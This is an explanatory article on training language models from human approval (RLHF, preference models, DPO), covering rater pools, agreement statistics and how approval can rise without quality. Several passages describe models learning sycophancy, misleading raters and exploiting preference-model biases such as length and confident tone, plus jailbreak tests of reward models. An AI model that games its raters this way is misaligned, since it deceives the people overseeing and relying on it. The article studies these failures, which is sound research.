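# Training AI models on approval: human raters, AI graders, and the gap between approval and quality

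## What it means to train a model on approval

Training on approval means rewarding an AI model for responses that people judge to be good. These people may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and a second AI model may stand in for them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. A *rater* is a person who judges responses. *Approval* is the judgement, whether a choice between two answers, a score or a thumbs-up. *Quality* is how good a response is by the standard the developers intend, such as correctness as judged by experts with ample time. The method works because approval and quality usually rise together, but where they diverge, training improves approval rather than quality.

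### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (*token*) that could come next, given the words so far. During *pretraining*, developers adjust the model until it predicts well across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, but it doesn't develop a consistent habit of answering users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, moved on to the governor of Florida, and ended with text about plant-breeding treaties and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other training after pretraining, replied in two sentences with the name and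 his dates in office.

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, each response receives a number called a *reward*, and an algorithm shifts the probabilities so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from. For a chess program, the reward can come from winning the game, while in RLHF it comes from raters, by way of a second model.

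The standard recipe has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established it with InstructGPT, OpenAI's retrained version of its GPT-3 model.

The first stage is imitation. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations, still by predicting the next token. This *supervised fine-tuning*, on roughly 13,000 prompts, produces a policy that behaves like an assistant, but its training so far includes only examples to copy, with no information about which of two answers is better.

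Contractors supplied that information by ranking between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then trained another language model, called a *preference model* or reward model, to read a prompt with a response and return a single number, which is higher for responses that raters would choose.

In the last stage, the policy answers prompts that come with no human judgements (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the preference model scores each answer in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward also includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, because a policy optimized too strongly for the score can keep raising it while its answers get worse. Developers can then collect new comparisons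 on the updated policy's responses and repeat the second and third stages.

### Why approval, when quality is the goal

For most tasks, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its designer would have to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula tends to satisfy the formula without doing what the designer intended. Yet almost anyone can pick the better of two attempts. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. For example, few people could show a robot with an inhuman body how to move its joints.

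The quality of text is also hard to capture in a formula. Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, but critics faulted it for agreeing poorly with human judgement. Training a model to imitate human text has a different flaw. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Tasks without a formula are common. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts in the InstructGPT data, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle comparatively well, made up about 18%.

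Some tasks have results that can be checked, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Developers now also train on the results of these checks, called *verifiable rewards*, and RLHF has become one component of a longer process. According to Lambert, RLHF dominates the part concerned with style and hard-to-quantify preferences, though even there he calls the reward "at best a proxy objective".

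### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Researchers had trained simple agents on human scores for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The raters judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward function learned from their choices scored the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The standard tasks had a true score that was hidden from the agent, so the researchers could check approval against the real goal, which is seldom possible with language tasks.

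They also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors are relatively mild because they average out over enough comparisons, but more data doesn't correct a consistent preference for the wrong kind of response.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They trained and monitored their raters more closely than in an earlier project, where raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the feedback-trained models' advantage came from their longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, the larger size the researchers tested, length explained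 about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the new models were now the default on the company's API.

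This is strong evidence that RLHF works, in the sense that it produces answers people prefer, but the main measure was still approval. Raters who had contributed no training data had the same preference, so the model was not just fitted to the quirks of 40 contractors. The preference could still reflect weaknesses common to all raters. Other measurements bear more directly on quality. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most InstructGPT models also beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the headline result, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. Quality therefore improved overall, but the preference figures alone would not have revealed this exception.

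### Quality, judgement and prediction

An RLHF project involves three quantities that are easy to run together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate them as follows:

- **True quality** is what the developers want, such as the correctness of a program. Establishing it may take several experts without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
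- **The rater's judgement** is what developers can collect in practice, typically from one person in a limited time.
- **The preference model's prediction** of that judgement is what the policy actually trains on, since no human could score every response.

A rater's judgement of a response can differ from its quality. The rater may miss a mistake or misread what the user wanted. The InstructGPT contractors had not written the customers' prompts and had to infer the intention behind them. A preference model can also mispredict the rater's judgement. InstructGPT's preference models matched the choices of the raters whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. These figures are better than they look, because the training raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and no single score can reproduce contradictory choices.

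An error from the first step can also pass through the second unchanged. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, which may have led raters to reward hedging and the preference model to learn the same preference. If so, the preference model predicted the raters correctly, but the raters had favoured the wrong thing.

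Wen and colleagues measured all three quantities in a programming task. True quality meant passing a full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The raters were students who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a preference model, so they substituted a score for passing the two simplest tests. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with true quality and 0.59 with the substitute score, which is close to the 0.63 between one human and another. Training a policy on that score therefore rewards something closer to the raters' view of a program than to the program's correctness.

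People can more easily notice when a policy exploits a flaw that only the preference model has than when it exploits a weakness of the raters. Answers that exploit the model's flaw may score well but still look bad to a person, who can reject them. When the weakness is the raters' own, the people checking the answers are likely to share it.

### What a rise in approval can hide

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a short identity shows how approval can grow without quality. Let *q* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that raters approve, known as the *false-positive rate*. Every approved answer is either correct or wrong, so

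approval = q·t + (1 − q)·f

Suppose a hypothetical model answers correctly 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, or 70%. The table compares two ways training might raise that rate to 80%.

| Invented example | q (correct) | t (correct answers approved) | f (wrong answers approved) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
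| Before training | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Only the false-positive rate rises | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Only correctness rises | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 80% |

In the second row, the model is wrong as often as before, but raters approve its wrong answers more often. In the third row, it makes half as many errors. Telling these cases apart requires measuring correctness separately, because the approval figure alone does not distinguish them.

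The identity also implies that each additional percentage point of correctness adds *t* − *f* points of approval. That is half a point in the first row and a quarter of a point once the false-positive rate has reached 0.65. As a model's wrong answers become more acceptable to raters, it gains less approval by being right, and if *f* ever equalled *t*, approval would carry no information about correctness. A rise in *t* is less worrying, since a clearer explanation can help a rater see that a correct answer is correct. For essays or advice, where quality is a matter of degree, the identity applies less exactly, but the problem is the same.

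Raters approve responses that don't deserve it for three main reasons. They can be *flattered*, favouring a response because it agrees with them or praises them. Researchers call a model's tendency to do this against the evidence *sycophancy*. Raters can also be *uninformed* because they see only part of what the model did. For example, a rater who reads an AI system's report that it has repaired a program, but never sees the program, is working under *partial observability*. Finally, raters can be *convinced* by a wrong answer even after examining the relevant material. These failures overlap, since a rater short of time is easier to convince, but they call for different remedies. Showing raters more of the model's work should help those who are uninformed, but it does much less to protect those who enjoy being agreed with.

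## Choosing raters and collecting their judgements

Before training on approval, a developer has to choose the raters, their instructions and pay, the question they will answer, and the responses they will see. The preference model learns from the judgements that result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a recent public dataset built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The dataset holds 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and covers general requests, science, programming, and conversations in 13 languages other than English.

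### Who judges

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, are plentiful and cheap, and their reactions may resemble those of ordinary users. But crowd workers may lack the knowledge to notice a technical error. A small trained team is easier to supervise. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors using a screening test that measured how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The researchers then answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. The drawback is that the model learns the tastes of about 40 people. Domain experts can catch errors that others miss, but they are scarce and expensive.

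HelpSteer3 mixes these approaches. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages needed fluency. The requirements for raters of general requests were less strict. The raters' locations also differed by task. For general requests, 57% were in the United States, while for code, 25% were in the United States and 35% were in India or Egypt.

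The choice of rater pool affects the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the crowd and expert verdicts differed 23.6% of the time (counting ties as a verdict) and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound because these are the easier cases. Both pools still ranked the six competing models in the same order, because the differences largely cancelled in the averages. A preference model trains on individual comparisons, so it may not benefit from that cancellation, although Jha did not test this.

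None of this proves the experts right, since the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time across the whole dataset. Developers should at least report which pool of raters they used, but few do. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which draws on an analysis by Chalkidis, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

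### Comparisons and scores

The simplest way to collect a judgement is to ask for a score, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items, and another to 81%. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner. The experts' rankings were somewhat closer to the group consensus when they compared items in pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they scored them (0.71 to 0.87).

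Comparisons also pick up smaller differences. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses separately and then compared them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the raters still showed a consistent preference.

A bare comparison doesn't show whether the winning response is any good. HelpSteer3 provides some of this information by offering seven options: either response may be slightly better, better or much better, or the rater can declare neither valid. There is no option for a tie. The NVIDIA team had removed it in the earlier dataset to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. But when raters have to choose, something irrelevant may decide a close call. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%.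 Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models' responses may have appeared second more often. Randomising the order keeps a preference for position from favouring any one model.

Developers can also ask raters to score each quality separately, which helps them find out why a response lost. HelpSteer3's raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. InstructGPT's contractors gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions, such as whether the response made something up. Ouyang and colleagues dropped an earlier question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text.

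However, raters don't separate these qualities cleanly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but their facts were no worse than usual. Crowd workers still marked them down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves, perhaps because a bad first impression affected the other ratings. A correctness score can therefore partly reflect the rater's overall opinion of the response.

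A single overall score has the opposite weakness. The same researchers had one group of crowd workers rate 900 responses from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten types of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less. Training a model on that score would reward answering more strongly than accuracy.

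### Instructions, time and pay

Written instructions tell raters how to trade one quality against another. HelpSteer3's guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should normally matter only when everything else is tied, in which case the shorter response is slightly better. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked about the winner. The guidelines also tell raters to generally favour readable formatting, such as lists and tables, so some of the preference for formatting in this dataset comes from NVIDIA's instructions.

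Instructions can also leave gaps in the data. HelpSteer3's raters skipped every request for medical, legal or financial advice, so a preference model trained only on this dataset has no judgements to learn from in areas where a plausible mistake can do serious harm. Priorities can also change between training and evaluation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing outputs for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They described the evaluation priorities as what they really cared about.

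Careful rating takes time. In an average HelpSteer3 comparison, the rater reads about 2,600 characters of conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, roughly 1,000 words in total. The rater then scores both responses, explains each helpfulness score in at least 50 words and justifies the final choice. Raters can use a search engine to check facts, but not AI tools, and every claim they look up adds minutes. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators look for shortcuts. This favours judging qualities that are visible at a glance, such as fluency, over those that need checking.

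Paying raters per item rewards speed, while paying them by the hour encourages more scrutiny but yields fewer judgements for the same budget. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied raters for HelpSteer3. Scale AI set pay by project, expertise and local living costs, while Translated had a policy that active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. Scale AI's raters often called one response clearly better, whereas the ratings from Translated's raters clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier and so produced smaller differences between responses.

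### Which responses to compare

A developer improving a particular model usually wants judgements on that model's own responses, because training will change those responses. Most of the responses compared for InstructGPT came from the model after its imitation stage, and some came from later versions. HelpSteer3 was meant for anyone to use, so its responses came from 17 models of very different sizes, with each pair drawn from two different models. The responses are therefore more varied, but a newer model may make mistakes that none of the 17 made.

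Pairs from a single policy are also harder to judge. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same feedback-trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a human. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike, developers therefore need judgements on the pairs where raters are least reliable.

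### How often raters agree

The InstructGPT contractors who passed a screening test agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the raters whom Ouyang and colleagues hired only for evaluation, without the test. Screening evidently did not produce higher agreement, though it was designed to select for other things. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 preference pairs.

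Newer datasets often report *Cohen's kappa* instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a two-way choice in which each side wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a κ of 0.46. When one answer dominates, agreement can be nearly perfect while κ is 0. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but because the first annotator accepted everything, chance agreement was also 99.5%, so κ is 0.

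HelpSteer3 reports a κ of 0.890, but most of its apparent improvement on InstructGPT comes from filtering. It also uses a different version of κ, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart. In the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw κ was 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgements and dropping widely split comparisons raised it to 0.843, and dropping comparisons with no overall winner raised it to 0.878. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports even lower unfiltered figures of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences inferred from the separate helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2.

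Raters also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when their first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many slight preferences are close to random.

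### What voting can and cannot correct

If raters make independent mistakes, collecting several judgements helps. Suppose that every comparison has a better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For *p* = 0.84 this is 0.706 + 0.026, or about 73%, the InstructGPT figure. A majority of three raters is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

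majority right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to 0.593 + 0.339, or about 93%. With five raters it is about 97%.

Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough test of the formulas. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. The formulas predict 78% for the majority if the researchers were about as accurate as the raters.

Agreement of 73% does not by itself show that raters are right 84% of the time, though. If everyone got the obvious 46% of comparisons right and tossed a coin for the rest, two raters would again agree 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time, and a majority vote would do no better. The formulas also assume that raters judge independently. The researchers in the summary project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but they could have reached that rate by persuading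 one another of the truth or of the same mistake.

A bias that all raters share is a worse problem. Suppose the worse answer sounds more confident in a fifth of comparisons, and each rater picks it 95% of the time in those cases. In the other comparisons, each rater is right 84% of the time, as before.

| Invented example | Two raters agree | One rater is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
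| Independent mistakes only | 73% | 84% | 93% |
| Shared bias in a fifth of comparisons | 77% | 68% | 75% |

The biased raters agree with each other more often, but they are less accurate. Adding votes raises the majority's accuracy towards 80% but never past it, because in the fifth of cases where the raters are biased, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Filtering for agreement can raise the share of biased comparisons. If the developer kept only the comparisons on which three raters were unanimous, that share would grow from 20% to about 26%. Filtering is still useful because it removes careless judgements. But HelpSteer3's κ of 0.890 is evidence that the remaining labels are consistent, and little evidence that they are correct.

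### Confident, long and well-formatted answers

To find a bias that raters share, researchers have to check them against something other than more raters of the same kind. Hosking and colleagues did this for tone. They instructed language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Crowd workers who never saw these instructions judged 1,500 responses. One group gave overall scores, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

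Crowd workers missed factual errors and misstatements of the prompt that these checks caught, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. The bias reversed for cautious responses, where crowd workers reported more factual errors than in responses with no special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of these comparisons. The researchers did the checks themselves while testing their own hypothesis, and the models date from 2023, but the design does isolate an effect of tone on judgements of fact.

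The case against complex language is weaker. Overall scores correlated with both complexity (0.53) and assertiveness (0.68), but these correlations don't show whether raters reward the style or good answers tend to have it. When the researchers checked the responses themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones, so raters were not obviously wrong to prefer them. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This weakly suggests that training on such preferences makes models more assertive, but the models also differed in many other ways.

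The clearest case of raters favoring length is still the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, where longer text explained about a third of one model's advantage. More recently, Zhang and colleagues examined samples of comparisons on which raters had disagreed. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32% respectively. Raters can therefore prefer longer answers on average even when many of them want a short one.

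HelpSteer3's raters often mention length in their written justifications, although the guidelines reserve it for breaking ties. A word about length or detail appears in 31% of the justifications, compared with 49% for a word about correctness. Some of the length and detail words, such as "comprehensive", may be praise for a complete answer. These figures come from ordinary ratings, where length varies together with content, so they can't show how much raters value extra words alone. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one on tone, holding the content fixed while changing the length or layout.

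Raters are sometimes right to prefer an answer for its form. A numbered list, for example, can make instructions easier to follow, which is part of quality. Form is a problem when it changes what raters believe about the facts, as assertiveness did. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, a related bias that concerns content as well as form.

### When no single label is correct

Often neither response is really better, so not all disagreement between raters is error, though this section has treated it that way so far. Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, they found that outright errors in a response, which one rater may miss or forgive, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref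 cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most of the rest involved taste or an unclear request. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people can reasonably prefer either.

In other cases, raters disagree because their values differ. One MultiPref user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the practice and the other listed methods. A rater who prefers the first hasn't overlooked anything. A majority vote here decides whose view the model will learn, whereas on an arithmetic problem it helps to find the right answer.

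*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to explain judgements that are neither mistakes nor expressions of a rater's values. People asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Others form a preference on the spot that shifts with the wording or the order of the options. Raters also understand questions differently, with some taking "helpful" to mean informative and others taking it to mean comforting.

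Repeating or rewording a question later can expose answers with no stable opinion behind them, which a developer can then give less weight. It won't expose a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended way, a problem that calls for a clearer question. Only a stable disagreement over a question that everyone understands alike is a real difference in values. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a person can be inconsistent on a hard question and still have a view worth counting.

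Recruiting a more diverse group of raters doesn't solve this if the developer then merges their answers into one label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training designed to reflect diversity can select a single target where several answers are acceptable. One alternative is to have raters mark every reply they find acceptable instead of naming a winner, as the annotators for *PairPref* did. Two annotators chose exactly the same set in 62% of 400 situations. Another is to keep each rater's judgement separately, so that the data still shows whether five raters split three to two or all agreed.

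## Fitting a model that predicts the raters' choices

To build a preference model, developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions and add a final layer that outputs a single number, the *score*. They then adjust the whole model until its scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

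P(A beats B) = σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The function σ, called the *sigmoid*, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater actually chose:

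loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

Suppose the model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.2. From this one-point gap, it predicts that the rater will choose the first response with 73% probability. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater does so, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses the second. Training on the comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected. That probability is 0.27 if the rater chose the first response and 0.73 if the rater chose the second.

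When raters disagree, the gap between the two responses' scores depends on how the raters split. If 73% choose the first response and 27% the second, training settles on a gap of one point, where the many small adjustments that widen the gap balance the few large ones that narrow it. The gap therefore reflects how reliably raters prefer a response, which can differ from how much better the response is. A trivial improvement produces a wide gap if every rater notices it, and a dangerous error may produce no gap if half of them miss it.

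The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the data as well as 1.2 and 0.2. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues state in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that RLHF ideally produces. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this zero is arbitrary. Two terrible answers can yield the same training data as two excellent ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a response is good, and scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

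### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and needs no separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the policy's score while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. For any given set of scores, the ideal policy under that aim has an exact formula:

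new probability = starting probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Here β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β lets the policy move further. (Rafailov and colleagues use the letter for the inverse of this quantity.) Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives

score = (1/β) × log(new probability / starting probability) + (1/β) × log Z

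The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A developer can therefore use the policy's probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the scores. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied gap between their scores is log 2 − log ½, or 1.39 points, which gives a predicted win rate of 80% and a loss of 0.22.

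DPO skips the stage of training a separate preference model, but it fits the same judgements under the same assumption about how raters choose. If raters favoured confident wrong answers, DPO would make such answers more probable, just as RLHF would. A DPO policy implies a score for every response, so *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for preference models, could also test DPO policies.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. However, its derivation assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response independently. A real network can't, because the same parameters affect many responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO can therefore make a model worse, even with unlimited, accurate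 data. Its example has a best, a middling and a worst response, and a policy with one adjustable number that can make the middling response more probable only by making the best one less probable. If most of the comparisons are between the middling and the worst response, DPO makes the middling one more probable and the best one less so, and average quality falls below where it started. Two-stage RLHF would not lower average quality in this setting, provided its scores were accurate.

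The example is deliberately tiny, and a model with billions of parameters has much more freedom. But when Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO to avoid the problem, their version also matched held-out human preferences better than the original on real language models. DPO can thus add its own error to those it learns from the raters, and the size of the added error depends on which responses the developer compared.

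### When raters differ in ways the model cannot see

A preference model usually has no information about who the rater was, which instructions they followed or how they understood the question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, without it, training with the Bradley-Terry loss produces scores that rank responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a rule voting theorists call the *Borda count*.

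The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Invented example | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Response B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| Response C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Most raters prefer A to each of its two rivals, yet B receives the highest score. Minimising the loss for this table puts B about 0.53 points above A, so the model predicts that B will beat A 63% of the time, although raters choose B only 45% of the time. No set of three scores can reproduce all three pairwise win rates. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the responses by their real average win rates, which is the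 Borda order.

B is a defensible winner, because nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. But the outcome depends on things unrelated to the merits of A and B. Without C in the comparison, A would win. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If A's supporters falsely reported preferring C to B, B's average would drop to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win with 0.55.

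Choices also don't show how much each rater has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares most users a small annoyance, but a few may lose their way of paying for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only choices can always recover which response has the greater average benefit, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar result for DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that when groups of raters differ systematically, developers may need richer judgements than a choice between two responses.

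The proof about Borda counts assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often, but real data are much sparser. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the preference model's training data didn't indicate which. The researchers tested preference models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A preference model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts. For one trained on both, the figure was 25.1%, because a harmful answer that does what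 the user asked can gain more for helpfulness than it loses for harmfulness.

To address this, they had the model predict a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the hidden context matters. Judging each response by the bottom of its range cut one such model's failure rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its accuracy on helpfulness. The models are from 2023, but the cause remains wherever a developer pools judgements that raters made by different standards.

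### What preference models learn by accident

A preference model can lower its loss by using any property of a response that correlates with winning, whether or not that property relates to quality. For example, if raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the model will tend to score those answers higher, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Length is the best-known case. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets, and later studies have repeatedly found preference models that reward length.

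*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The preference models tested favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too.

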